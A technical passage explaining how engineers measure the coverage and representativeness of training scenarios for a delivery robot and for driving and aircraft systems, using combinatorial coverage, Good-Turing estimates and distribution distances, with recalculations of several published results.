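The simplest measure is range use, which is the distance between the lowest and highest values in the data divided by the width of the range in the ODD. Suppose the robot's ODD allows slopes from 0% to 15%. If the training streets have slopes from 0% to 3%, except for one at 11.5%, range use is 11.5 / 15, or 77%, mostly because of that one street.

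Bin coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one scenario. With fifteen bins of one percentage point each, the same streets fall into only four, so bin coverage is 27%. This describes the streets more fairly, but a suite can fill every bin of every variable and still lack important combinations, such as a steep slope in the rain.

Covering every full combination is rarely possible. Ten variables with five values each have 9,765,625. Combinatorial coverage instead looks at t variables at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

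CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations of t values and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data D. For pairs, t is 2. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 value pairs. A suite that contains 900 of them has a pairwise coverage of 80%.

A scenario with k variables contains "k choose t" combinations of t values, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes, so each scenario here contains 45 value pairs. The last column below gives the smallest number of scenarios that could cover every combination. Real suites need more, because so few scenarios can seldom be arranged to cover them all.

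| Variables taken together | Combinations | Minimum scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The argument for stopping at a small t comes from studies of ordinary software. According to NIST's page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all software failures involve between one and six factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to analyse, but that testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws in those 109. The most complex flaw needed four conditions. Testing pairs would have revealed a smaller share of failures in a web server, where Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs another 30%, and that three or fewer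 parameters accounted for almost 90%.

Pairwise coverage misses failures that need three or more particular conditions at once. Consider four scenarios for the delivery robot:

- dry pavement, day, no pedestrians;
- dry pavement, night, crowded;
- wet pavement, day, crowded;
- wet pavement, night, no pedestrians.

The suite's scenarios contain all 12 value pairs, so pairwise coverage is 100%. But none of them is wet, dark and crowded at once, so testing with the suite won't reveal whether street lights reflected in the wet pavement hide people from the camera.

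In ordinary software, a faulty pair of settings usually causes a failure whenever the two occur together, so one test is enough. A learned policy might fail in only one run out of five, and a single test would then miss the fault 80% of the time. Covering a combination once is even less adequate for training, because the agent learns hardly anything from a single encounter.

A variant called set-difference coverage measures the share of combinations in the operational data that are absent from the training data. If the robot's first month of logs contains 800 value pairs and 40 of them never occurred in training, the result is 5%, and the engineers know which 40 pairs to add. The measure doesn't require a list of every valid combination, but it weights a pair seen on one trip the same as a pair seen on every trip.

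In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study with several classical machine-learning algorithms on one public dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that skewed data frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Adding more data did not always undo the effect.

### Measuring coverage without bins

Engineers who use bins must choose where each bin begins and ends. Geometric measures avoid that choice by treating each scenario as a point, with one coordinate per variable, and estimating how much of the permitted space the points cover. The April paper by Stefani and colleagues summarises a comparison of three such measures, all of which become harder to interpret as the number of variables grows.

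The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. With two variables, it looks like a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. The hull includes any gaps between the points, so if the robot trained only at dawn and dusk, the hull would still include noon.

With many variables, the hull can also be far too small. Suppose engineers start from a scenario with every variable near the middle of its range, then set each variable in turn to its lowest and highest value. Range use is then 100% for every variable. The hull fills half of the space with two variables, but only 1/10!, or about 0.00003%, with ten. With ten variables, the hull of 1,024 scenarios, one for each combination of extremes, would fill the whole space even though none of them included a value between the extremes.

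The second measure puts a ball of fixed radius (a hypersphere) around each point and calculates the total space the balls cover, counting overlaps once. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) uses ellipsoids similarly. The result depends heavily on the radius. In a ten-dimensional space where every variable's range has length 1, a million scenarios cover at most 0.026% of the space with a radius of 0.1 and up to 26% with a radius of 0.2. With a radius of 0.25, the balls' volumes add up to 243% of the space before subtracting overlaps. Balls near the edge also extend outside the permitted space, so the reported coverage can exceed 100% unless engineers trim them.

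Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each point and adds the bumps together, so gaps are regions where the total is low. Stefani and colleagues describe it as the more scalable way to find gaps, but choosing the bump width raises a problem like choosing the radius. Even with a million scenarios spread at random over ten variables, a new situation would typically be more than a fifth of a variable's full range from its nearest neighbour. Narrow bumps therefore show gaps almost everywhere, while wide bumps can hide a real gap, for example by making snow appear covered because the suite contains plenty of rain. It is safer to apply these measures to two or three variables at a time and report the result for several widths.

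### Gaps in the data and gaps in the categories

All these measures depend on a list of variables or categories, and that list can be flawed, as can the data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD and whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data. For the delivery robot, the first check might show that no recording contains snow, and the second that several recordings contain a dog lead stretched across the pavement, which fits none of the categories.

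To answer the first, they label scenarios with tags taken from the ODD and calculate

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C)).

Here |L| is the number of tags, |C| is the number of scenario categories, and N(L, C) counts the scenarios in category C that carry tag L. The sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. Capping each count at n prevents a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another.

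They tried this on highD, a public collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in. Each of the 18 tags appeared at least ten times in every category, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%. The rarest pairing of tag and category had 12 scenarios and would score 12% at n = 100. None of the tags describes weather, light or road layout, so the 100% applies only to the types, positions and movements of vehicles.

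For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues measured the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, there was either no nearby vehicle or none doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would have raised the figure to 100%. A category as vague as "driving on a motorway" would have done the same, but they warn that such a broad category could miss important information.

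Counting vehicles makes such a shortcut harder. The share of nearby vehicles that played a main part in at least one scenario reached 100% only for those in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. Vehicles two lanes away never played a main part. That omission matters if such a vehicle could affect the automated car, for instance by crossing both lanes to reach an exit.

Labelling errors distort all these figures. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained a program to detect 68 kinds of traffic conflict in a collection of 90,000 driving scenes. The program takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.80. If a conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes but the program wrongly reports it in 0.1% of them, the database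 will appear to contain 90 examples. A person should therefore look at some examples from each rare category before anyone counts that category as covered.

### How much data a rare category needs

Engineers can also estimate how likely it is that their data lack a whole category. Suppose a category has probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent. The chance that n trips all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

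n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For a category that occurs once in 10,000 trips, this comes to 29,956 trips.

The formula covers one category. If there are 100 categories, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on a trip, the engineers will still have missed about five after 29,956 trips. They would need about 76,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing all 100. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, and a common example is working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards.

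Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned it into a rule for when to stop collecting driving data:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into categories and calculate the frequency of each.
2. Add a hypothetical category that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability p_new, and scale the others down so that everything adds up to 1.
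3. Simulate random draws until every category has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, by which a chosen share of the simulations, such as 95%, had finished.
5. Stop collecting if the real data contain more than S scenarios and no new category has turned up.

One example uses an invented motorway dataset with 45 categories and 50,000 scenarios. For a hypothetical unseen category with p_new = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, S was 46,561, which is below 50,000, so collection could stop. The number of known categories made little difference as long as all of them were more common than the hypothetical one, because the rarest category takes longest to appear.

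Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no unseen category this common exists. The calculation shows only that if such a category existed, the data would very probably contain it. The choice of p_new also matters, and they admit it is difficult. For a fleet that makes 20,000 deliveries a day, a category with a probability of 1 in 10,000 comes up twice a day on average.

### Categories found by clustering

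In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find the categories, rather than having experts write them, and then applied Hauer's calculation. They also used highD, with 9,841 scenarios for training and 4,217 for testing. Each scenario lasts three seconds and contains the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles.

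The network compresses a scenario into 64 numbers, replaces them with the nearest entry in a list of prototypes, and reconstructs the scenario from that prototype. Training adjusts the prototypes to make the reconstructions more accurate, and moves rarely used ones towards the data so that few go unused. Each prototype then serves as a category of scenarios.

Roßberg and colleagues tried lists of 64, 128 and 256 prototypes. The network used every prototype in the two shorter lists and 253 in the longest. Longer lists gave more accurate reconstructions, but the network's accuracy in predicting lane changes stayed at about 86%. The table shows their calculations of how many scenarios are needed for 95% confidence of seeing every category, including a hypothetical new one.

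| Frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 training scenarios meet only the lowest requirement, 3,853. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more categories require more data. Their result is compatible with Hauer's finding that the number of categories hardly matters, though they see a contradiction. Dividing the same data more finely creates rarer categories, which require more draws. A category with one scenario out of 9,841 needs about 29,500 draws by itself, close to the 29,986 in the table. In the bottom row, the new category is again the rarest, and the three figures nearly agree.

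These numbers are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, far fewer than the trillions required by the formula. One result, 29,544 draws, is even lower than the 29,956 needed for a single category of that frequency.

A more serious problem is that the data were balanced to include roughly equal numbers of scenarios in which drivers kept their lane, moved left and moved right. On a real motorway, most drivers keep their lane most of the time. The calculated sample sizes therefore apply to the balanced collection and can't be used to work out how many hours of real motorway traffic would be enough. The network also assigns every scenario to its nearest prototype, however poor the match, so it would put a new kind of situation in an existing category. Engineers could look for such situations among the scenarios that the network reconstructs worst.

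### Estimating the unseen share

Hauer's method requires someone to choose the frequency of the hypothetical category. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids that choice. It gives the total probability of all unseen categories together:

unseen probability ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. Suppose the delivery robot's first 10,000 trips fall into 120 categories:

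| Times the category appeared | Categories | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| 3 to 10 times | 25 | 140 |
| More than 10 times | 50 | 9,800 |

The estimate is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. This works because if we remove one trip at random and treat it as the next trip, its category would be new only if it is one of the 30 that appeared once, which has a 0.3% chance. With counts like these, the usual 95% range is about 0.15% to 0.45%.

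So roughly one future trip in 330 will belong to a category the robot has not yet encountered. If it failed on half of those trips, they would add 0.15 percentage points to its failure rate, more than the whole street rate of 0.10% in the first section's example. The estimate can't identify the missing categories or show whether they are dangerous.

### Why logged driving breaks the formulas

Both methods assume independent draws, as if each trip were picked at random from all the trips the robot could make. Scenes from logged driving are not independent, because conditions persist from one scene to the next. A car that spends ten minutes passing a single set of roadworks produces 60 ten-second scenes of it. In highD, a lorry's lane change can also appear in the scenarios of every vehicle around it.

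Suppose a log contains 30,000 scenes from 300 drives, and the scenes within each drive are nearly alike. The data are then worth about 300 independent draws. By the 3/p rule, they give a 95% chance of having seen a category that occurs on 1% of drives. If all 30,000 scenes were treated as independent, the rule would wrongly give the same chance for a category that occurs in only 0.01% of scenes.

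Good-Turing errs in the same direction. Rare conditions arrive in bursts, so few categories appear exactly once and the estimate of the unseen share is too low. Engineers can partly correct for this by removing a whole day at a time instead of a single trip. Suppose that in the example above, another 120 trips belong to categories that appeared several times, but only on one day. Then 150 of the 10,000 trips belong to categories that would be missing from the log if their day were removed. The estimated unseen share for a new day rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

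Even this correction assumes that future days resemble past ones. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the types of scenarios that occur in the mountains.

A scenario generator with fixed settings can make independent draws. The formulas then estimate what the generator has yet to produce, which may have little to do with what has yet to happen on real streets.

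### From scenarios offered to states visited

Even with a complete scenario suite, a reinforcement learning agent may not visit every state the scenarios make possible, because the states it visits also depend on when episodes end, what behavior the reward encourages and how much the agent explores.

Early termination leaves the training set with fewer examples of whatever comes late in an episode, like the street crossing in the first section, and each obstacle along a route reduces the number further. If a half-trained robot gets past each of three obstacles half the time, it reaches a crowded bus stop beyond them in one episode out of eight. Starting some episodes just before the bus stop gives the robot more practice there.

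The reward can make the agent avoid a situation altogether. Suppose the delivery robot can arrive in 10 seconds through a crowd or in 14 by a detour. With the reward of 2,000 points, the penalty of 200 and the discount from the first section, arriving is worth about 1,210 points through the crowd and 990 by the detour. If a collision happens halfway, the detour is better whenever the chance of a collision in the crowd exceeds about 16%.

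Early in training that chance might be 30%, so the robot learns to take the detour. It then gets little practice in crowds, even though the suite includes them as often as before. With practice it might have reduced the risk to 5%, and going through the crowd would then earn more than the detour. If a delivery later takes the robot down a street with no detour, it will have to handle a crowd with the skills it had early in training.

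Exploration can delay this. PPO samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so the robot sometimes enters the crowd even when the detour is more probable. These visits become rarer as training makes the policy less random. Random actions also take the robot to positions, such as the edge of the kerb, that the finished policy may seldom reach if it always picks the most probable action. A count over all of training therefore mixes the experience of many different policies.

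To reconstruct what happened, engineers should log:

- the scenario, its random seed and the version of the policy;
- the categories of state the agent entered, when it entered them and how long it stayed;
- the actions it took, with their probabilities;
- the rewards, and the reason each episode ended;
- what happened after each entry, such as a collision, a detour or a successful passage.

Saving billions of steps would take a lot of storage, but engineers can keep running counts for each category and save complete episodes only for rare conditions and failures. Christensen and colleagues similarly merge repeated records in their description of an ODD and keep the visit counts as evidence of coverage. Counting separate entries into a category is more informative than counting steps, because a robot that waits a minute at a crossing records 300 steps there and learns little from most of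 them.

An invented record for a million training episodes shows what such a log can reveal:

| Condition | Episodes offering it | Episodes that entered it | Entered in the last 100,000 episodes | Passed safely in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street crossing | 200,000 | 120,000 | 19,000 | 98% |
| Crowded pavement | 100,000 | 25,000 | 150 | 71% |
| Reversing car | 50,000 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 60% |

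Earlier versions of the policy made almost all of the 25,000 visits to crowded pavements. About 10,000 of the last 100,000 episodes included a crowded pavement, but the robot entered one in only 150. By contrast, the robot met a reversing car in 30,000 episodes and still fails to get past safely 40% of the time, perhaps because the car comes into the camera's view too late. More practice with the same camera may not help.

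### Why a visit does not establish competence

The most direct evidence of an agent's competence comes from running the finished policy on new scenarios in each category and recording the outcomes. Visit counts from training can't replace these tests, because an agent can visit a state thousands of times and fail every time. It can also succeed there and later forget how, or succeed only because other road users gave way. The visit record does help engineers decide where to test most thoroughly.

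While a vehicle is operating, nobody can stop to run such tests. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, propose estimating competence from the training data and the current scene:

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity).

Each scene is represented as a graph of lanes, crossings, vehicles and the connections between them, which is searched for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or driving with a vehicle ahead. A scene's coverage is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns as it, divided by a required number n and capped at 1. Its complexity is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. Competence is coverage multiplied by one minus complexity. If n is 2,000, a scene with 500 matches and a complexity of 0.3 has a competence of 0.25 × 0.7,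 or about 0.18.

They tested the idea on a neural network that plans a car's path. They trained it on recorded driving in Singapore, not by reinforcement learning, and evaluated it on recordings from Boston. Its errors fell as estimated competence rose, but the correlations were only −0.09 to −0.10, so competence explains about 1% of the variation in error. The share of planned paths that ended more than two metres from the real one rose at first, from the lowest competence band to the middle one.

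Braat and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a planner can be right in an unfamiliar scene, as theirs was when it stayed still behind another vehicle. The second is that the nine patterns may leave out something important, such as the side of the road people drive on, which differs between the two cities. None of the patterns includes it, so a straight road in Boston counts as familiar.

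The coverage counts also treat neighbouring moments as separate examples. The Singapore data contain 508 scenes on, entering or leaving a roundabout, but the scenes are half a second apart, so they cover just over four minutes of driving. Counting separate passes through a roundabout would better show how much the planner had to learn from. The correlation is so weak that a vehicle could not safely rely on the score to decide when to hand over control, though the score might help engineers choose which scenes to test.

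## Measuring whether the training conditions occur in the right proportions

A training set can contain every condition on the engineers' list but in the wrong proportions. To measure the mismatch, engineers compare the frequencies in the training data with the target distribution and summarize the differences as a single number. They use several such measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two training sets ranks closer to the target.

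The training frequencies can come from the scenario suite or from the log of visited states. The log is a better measure of what the agent practised, because the agent may rarely reach a condition that is common in the suite.

### Five measures on one example

On the street, the delivery robot from the first section meets a clear pavement on 70% of trips, an obstacle on 25%, a street crossing on 4.9% and a reversing car on 0.1%. The even suite gives each of these four conditions a 25% share. The matched suite has 70.1% clear pavement, 25% obstacles, 4.9% street crossings and no reversing cars. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of condition i on the street and qᵢ is its share in the suite.

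Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

D_TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two distributions have no condition in common. For the even suite it is ½ × (0.45 + 0 + 0.201 + 0.249) = 0.45, so engineers would have to move 45% of the scenarios into other categories to match the street. It also equals the largest gap between the suite's share and the street's share for any group of conditions. Here that group is crossings and reversing cars, which together make up 50% of the even suite but only 5% of street trips.

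The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This measure is 0 for identical shares and has no upper limit. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so the even suite scores 0.64 in the order shown and 1.53 if street and suite are swapped. The order shown gives a high value when the suite lacks something the street has, which is usually the worse fault in a training set.

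The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, then takes the mean of the two KL divergences. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The chi-squared test works with counts. If a suite has n scenarios, of which Oᵢ contain condition i, then

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ).

With four conditions, a random sample of street trips would give a χ² above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so testers usually reject a suite that exceeds this value. For fixed proportions, χ² grows with n. Dividing by n and taking the square root removes that growth:

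V = √(χ² / n) = √(Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ)

Stefani and colleagues call this Cramér's V and note that it equals Cohen's w. The name matters because the two measures have different scales. Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues (2023) explain in *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum* that Cramér's V was designed for tables that cross two variables, where it cannot exceed 1. Cohen's w compares one list of counts with expected shares, and it can be much larger.

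| Measure | Even suite | Matched suite |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence, street to suite | 0.64 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.18 | 0.0003 |
| χ² for 10,000 scenarios | 631,148 | 10.0 |
| V | 7.94 | 0.032 |

Nearly all of the even suite's V of 7.94 comes from reversing cars, which are 250 times as common there as on the street. The matched suite scores almost perfectly on three of the five measures, even though it lacks the condition in which the robot is most likely to fail. All five measures depend on how common a condition is, not how dangerous it is.

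### Empty bins, bin width and sample size

The matched suite's KL divergence is infinite because the suite has no reversing cars, so the formula divides by zero. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a floor probability of one in a million and rescaling the rest. The matched suite then scores 0.006, but it would score 0.020 with a floor of one in a trillion. They document the floor and use the same one for every variable, which makes results comparable, but the scores still depend on an arbitrary choice of floor. With either floor, a missing condition that is rare on the street barely raises the score.

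Wider bins can hide the gap completely. If the engineers merge reversing cars and street crossings into one category, "vehicles crossing the robot's path", the matched suite has no empty bin and its KL divergence falls to 0.00001. The even suite's V drops from 7.94 to 2.08, even though no scenario has changed. Merging categories can lower these distances but never raise them.

Narrow bins, by contrast, make random variation look like a mismatch. Suppose a target has 100 equally likely bins, and engineers draw 1,000 scenarios at random from that target. The total variation distance will still be about 0.12 and V about 0.31. With ten bins, the figures would be about 0.04 and 0.09. To estimate this noise for their own categories, engineers can draw many random suites of the same size from the target and measure each one. A distance within the range of those measurements is not evidence of a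 mismatch.

Sample size can determine whether a suite passes the chi-squared test. The matched suite passes with 5,000 scenarios (χ² = 5.0) but fails with 10,000 in the same proportions (χ² = 10.0). Here the larger sample gives the better result, because the suite is missing reversing cars. But a suite with 70.2% clear pavements and 24.8% obstacles, otherwise identical to the street, passes with 100,000 scenarios (χ² = 2.2) and fails with 1.97 million (χ² = 43), even though its V is 0.005 at both sizes. Because the test checks for any difference at all, a suite will nearly always fail it with enough data.

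### The DLR's test on aircraft data

That last figure, 1.97 million, is the number of rows in the simulation data that Stefani and colleagues tested in their August 2026 paper on aircraft collision avoidance. They had generated the data for earlier experiments unrelated to representativeness and reused them to try out the procedure. They assumed target distributions based on expert knowledge, either a bell curve or equal shares for all bins.

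They began with the chi-squared test but soon dropped it. To find out why its results were unusable, they applied it to the time until closest approach, whose values their simulation distributes almost evenly by design. The test rejected even this variable with every number of bins they tried, so they could not use it to distinguish a good match from a bad one. They attribute this to the sample size. Another likely cause is that the test assumes independent observations, whereas these rows, like the logged driving scenes in the previous section, are successive moments from the same journeys.

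They replaced the test with two conditions for each variable. Every bin must contain at least one row, and both the KL divergence and V must be within a set limit, such as the limit for a "good" rating. They rate a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.50 or more as a fail. For V, the corresponding limits are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

| Variable | Bins filled | KL divergence | V as reported |
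|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical system: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical system: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: distance | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
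| Horizontal system: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal system: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows most clearly why coverage is not enough. The data fill nearly 90% of the bins and span 93% of the permitted range. But most rows lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's height, while the assumed bell curve spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. Most of the KL divergence comes from height differences between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet, where the target distribution has many rows and the data have few. According to the paper, a bell curve that broad may itself be wrong, because realistic encounters also cluster at small height differences.

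Four variables meet both conditions. For three of the others, the KL divergence and V give conflicting results, which Stefani and colleagues attribute to empty bins inflating the KL divergence. They conclude that the two measures complement each other and that engineers should use both.

### Why the two measures probably agree

The printed values of V look too small. When two distributions differ only slightly, the KL divergence is approximately V²/2. The distance variable's KL divergence of 0.0236 therefore implies a V of about √(2 × 0.0236), or 0.22. The reported value, 0.0212, is smaller by a factor of 10.2. The factor is 10.3 for the horizontal system's time variable. The 100 bins give 99 degrees of freedom, and √99 is about 9.95, so it looks as if someone divided V by √99.

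The chi-squared test's rejection supports this. If the vertical system's time variable had a V of 0.0013 under the paper's formula, χ² could be at most 1,970,000 × 0.0013², or 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only values above about 123, so this variable would have passed. Undoing a division by √99 multiplies χ² by 99, giving up to 330. The test would reject that value, as the paper reports it did.

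Empty bins can't explain the disagreement over relative altitude either. Each empty bin adds its target share to V², so if V is 0.1682, the empty bins together hold at most 0.1682², or 2.8%, of the target. With the floor of one in a million, they could add at most about 0.3 to the KL divergence, well short of the reported 1.0382, and nearly empty bins are subject to much the same limit.

In its discussion, the paper describes V as normalising χ² by the sample size "and the degrees of freedom", but its formula divides only by the sample size. The R function *cramerVFit* uses a version of V that divides by both. It gives exactly 1 when all counts fall into one of several equally likely categories, which requires dividing by the degrees of freedom as well.

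This is an inference from the printed numbers, and not all of them fit it. The other aircraft's speed, which has 20 bins, is off by a factor of about 15 rather than the expected √19, or 4.4. The vertical system's time variable is also off by about 15, though its KL divergence is printed with too few digits for a firm comparison. A set of 100 bins cannot be 89.65% full, so the calculation must have used some other set of bins at least once.

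If the inference is right, multiplying by √99 gives a V of 1.67 for relative altitude, 2.35 for vertical speed and 2.77 for bearing. All three then fail on both measures, so the measures no longer disagree for these variables. The V for distance becomes 0.21, which counts as only moderate, so distance would no longer meet the second condition. The main finding stands, because the altitude data don't follow the assumed target however V is calculated.

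There is a case for dividing V, but the rating limits that Stefani and colleagues use come from the undivided measure. Ben-Shachar and colleagues argue for a measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and propose one that divides w by its largest possible value, √(1/p_min − 1), where p_min is the smallest expected share. For 100 equal bins this value is √99. For the robot's street, where the rarest condition has a share of 0.1%, it is √999, which reduces the even suite's 7.94 to 0.25. The division can also change a rating. If a data set were spread evenly over only 50 of 100 equally likely bins, its total variation distance would be 0.5 and its undivided V would be 1, a clear fail, but its divided V would be 0.1005, on the border between excellent and good.

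### When the target itself is uncertain

The distances so far are all calculated as if the target were known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead calculate a range of distances to account for the engineers' limited knowledge of the real environment.

They start with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over all possible sets of shares that add up to 100%. It has two settings. The prior mean yᵢ is the engineers' first guess at the share of category i, and the prior strength n₀ states how many observations that guess is worth. After n real observations, of which kᵢ fall into category i, the estimated share is

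θᵢ = (n₀yᵢ + kᵢ) / (n₀ + n).

Nobody knows exactly how many observations a guess is worth, so they let this number, n₀, vary over a range, such as 5 to 20, and report the smallest and largest resulting distances.

Suppose the delivery company has logged 200 real trips: 142 with a clear pavement, 49 with an obstacle, nine with a crossing and none with a reversing car. Its engineers begin with a guess of 25% for each condition. With n₀ = 5, the estimated shares are 69.9%, 24.5%, 5.0% and 0.6%, and the matched suite's total variation distance from them is 0.007. Raising n₀ to 20 gives the guess more weight, which raises the estimate for reversing cars to 2.3% and the distance to 0.037. After 2,000 trips in the same proportions, the distance varies only from 0.007 to 0.008 between these two values of n₀. If the distance varies widely with n₀, the engineers need more data before they rely on the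 result.

This range, however, reflects only changes in the strength of the prior, so it is not a confidence interval. The true distance in this example, 0.001, lies outside both ranges. The method uses the average estimate for each share, which leaves out random sampling variation. With nine crossings in 200 trips, the true share of crossings could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 8%. The Dirichlet distribution contains this uncertainty, so engineers could account for it by drawing many possible sets of shares from the distribution and calculating the distance for each.

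The largest distance always occurs at an end of the range for n₀, but the smallest can occur inside it, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that both occur at the ends. Suppose a suite has 30% wet trips, the logs have 20 wet trips out of 100, and the first guess was 60%. The estimate is 22% with n₀ = 5 and 33% with n₀ = 50. At some value of n₀ between these, the estimate is exactly 30% and the distance is zero. Engineers who need only an upper limit on the distance can ignore this.

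### Recalculating the published example

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on the driving suite from the second section, which has 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories and gives extra weight to five difficult conditions. They report a total variation distance between 0.0011 and 0.0045 and conclude that the suite is highly representative.

The reported total variation distances are surprisingly small for a suite designed to differ from normal driving. The category that combines all five difficult conditions has 51 scenarios, where natural proportions would give 27. That is a difference of 1.5 percentage points, and the total variation distance cannot be smaller than the difference in any single category. Calculated over all 32 categories from the published tables and weights, the distance is 0.106, more than 20 times the largest reported value.

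The way the reported distances change with the prior strength suggests what happened:

| Prior strength n₀ | Reported distance | 0.366 × n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00114 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00227 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.00452 |

Entering the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the observations kᵢ would produce the pattern in the last column. The estimate of the real environment would then consist almost entirely of the suite, and the comparison would be between the suite and a slightly altered copy of itself. The paper's wording also suggests that the example used the suite's scenarios this way, since it says a stronger prior moves the estimate away from the observed "scenario frequencies". The example lists no separate counts from real driving.

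This is also an inference, and one number doesn't fit. The pattern requires a distance of 0.366 between the suite and the prior, but the published tables give 0.106. The calculation may have used different tables.

This mistake would make almost any suite appear representative. If the delivery robot's suite has 1,600 scenarios, 400 for each condition, and the prior uses the true street shares with n₀ = 10, the distance should be 0.45. Using the suite's own counts as the observations gives 0.0028 instead, and doubling the suite's size would halve that. The formulas are sound as long as the counts come from real operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the dependence between the two distributions for future work, because in practice both often come from the same limited data.

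### Matching each variable separately

Stefani and colleagues compare each variable with its target separately and do not assess the joint distribution. This keeps the calculation small, but it can miss a mismatch of any size. Suppose that, both on the street and in the suite, half of all trips are in rain and half are in the dark, but it rains only in the dark on the street and only by day in the suite. Each variable matches its target, yet the two distributions share no combination of weather and light, so their total variation distance is 1.

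A suite built by multiplying the second section's shares for road, weather and time of day has a smaller distance, 0.12 over the eight combinations.

Checking pairs of variables detects more mismatches but can still miss some. The previous section listed four pavement scenarios that contain every pair of values for surface, light and pedestrians. Suppose all eight combinations were equally common on the street. A suite divided equally among those four scenarios would match the share of every pair exactly, yet its joint distance would be 0.5.

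This problem also affects generated traffic. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier comparison by Feng and colleagues, who checked vehicle speeds and gaps between vehicles separately against real traffic. A generator could pass both checks while producing its shortest gaps at its highest speeds, a combination that might be rare among real drivers.

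One remedy is to compare full combinations of variables, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do with their 32 categories. With many variables, nearly every category is empty and random variation obscures the result, so engineers have to choose which variables to compare jointly. It makes sense to choose those likely to cause a failure together, such as darkness, rain and pedestrians for a robot that steers by camera.

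### Measuring how far apart the values are

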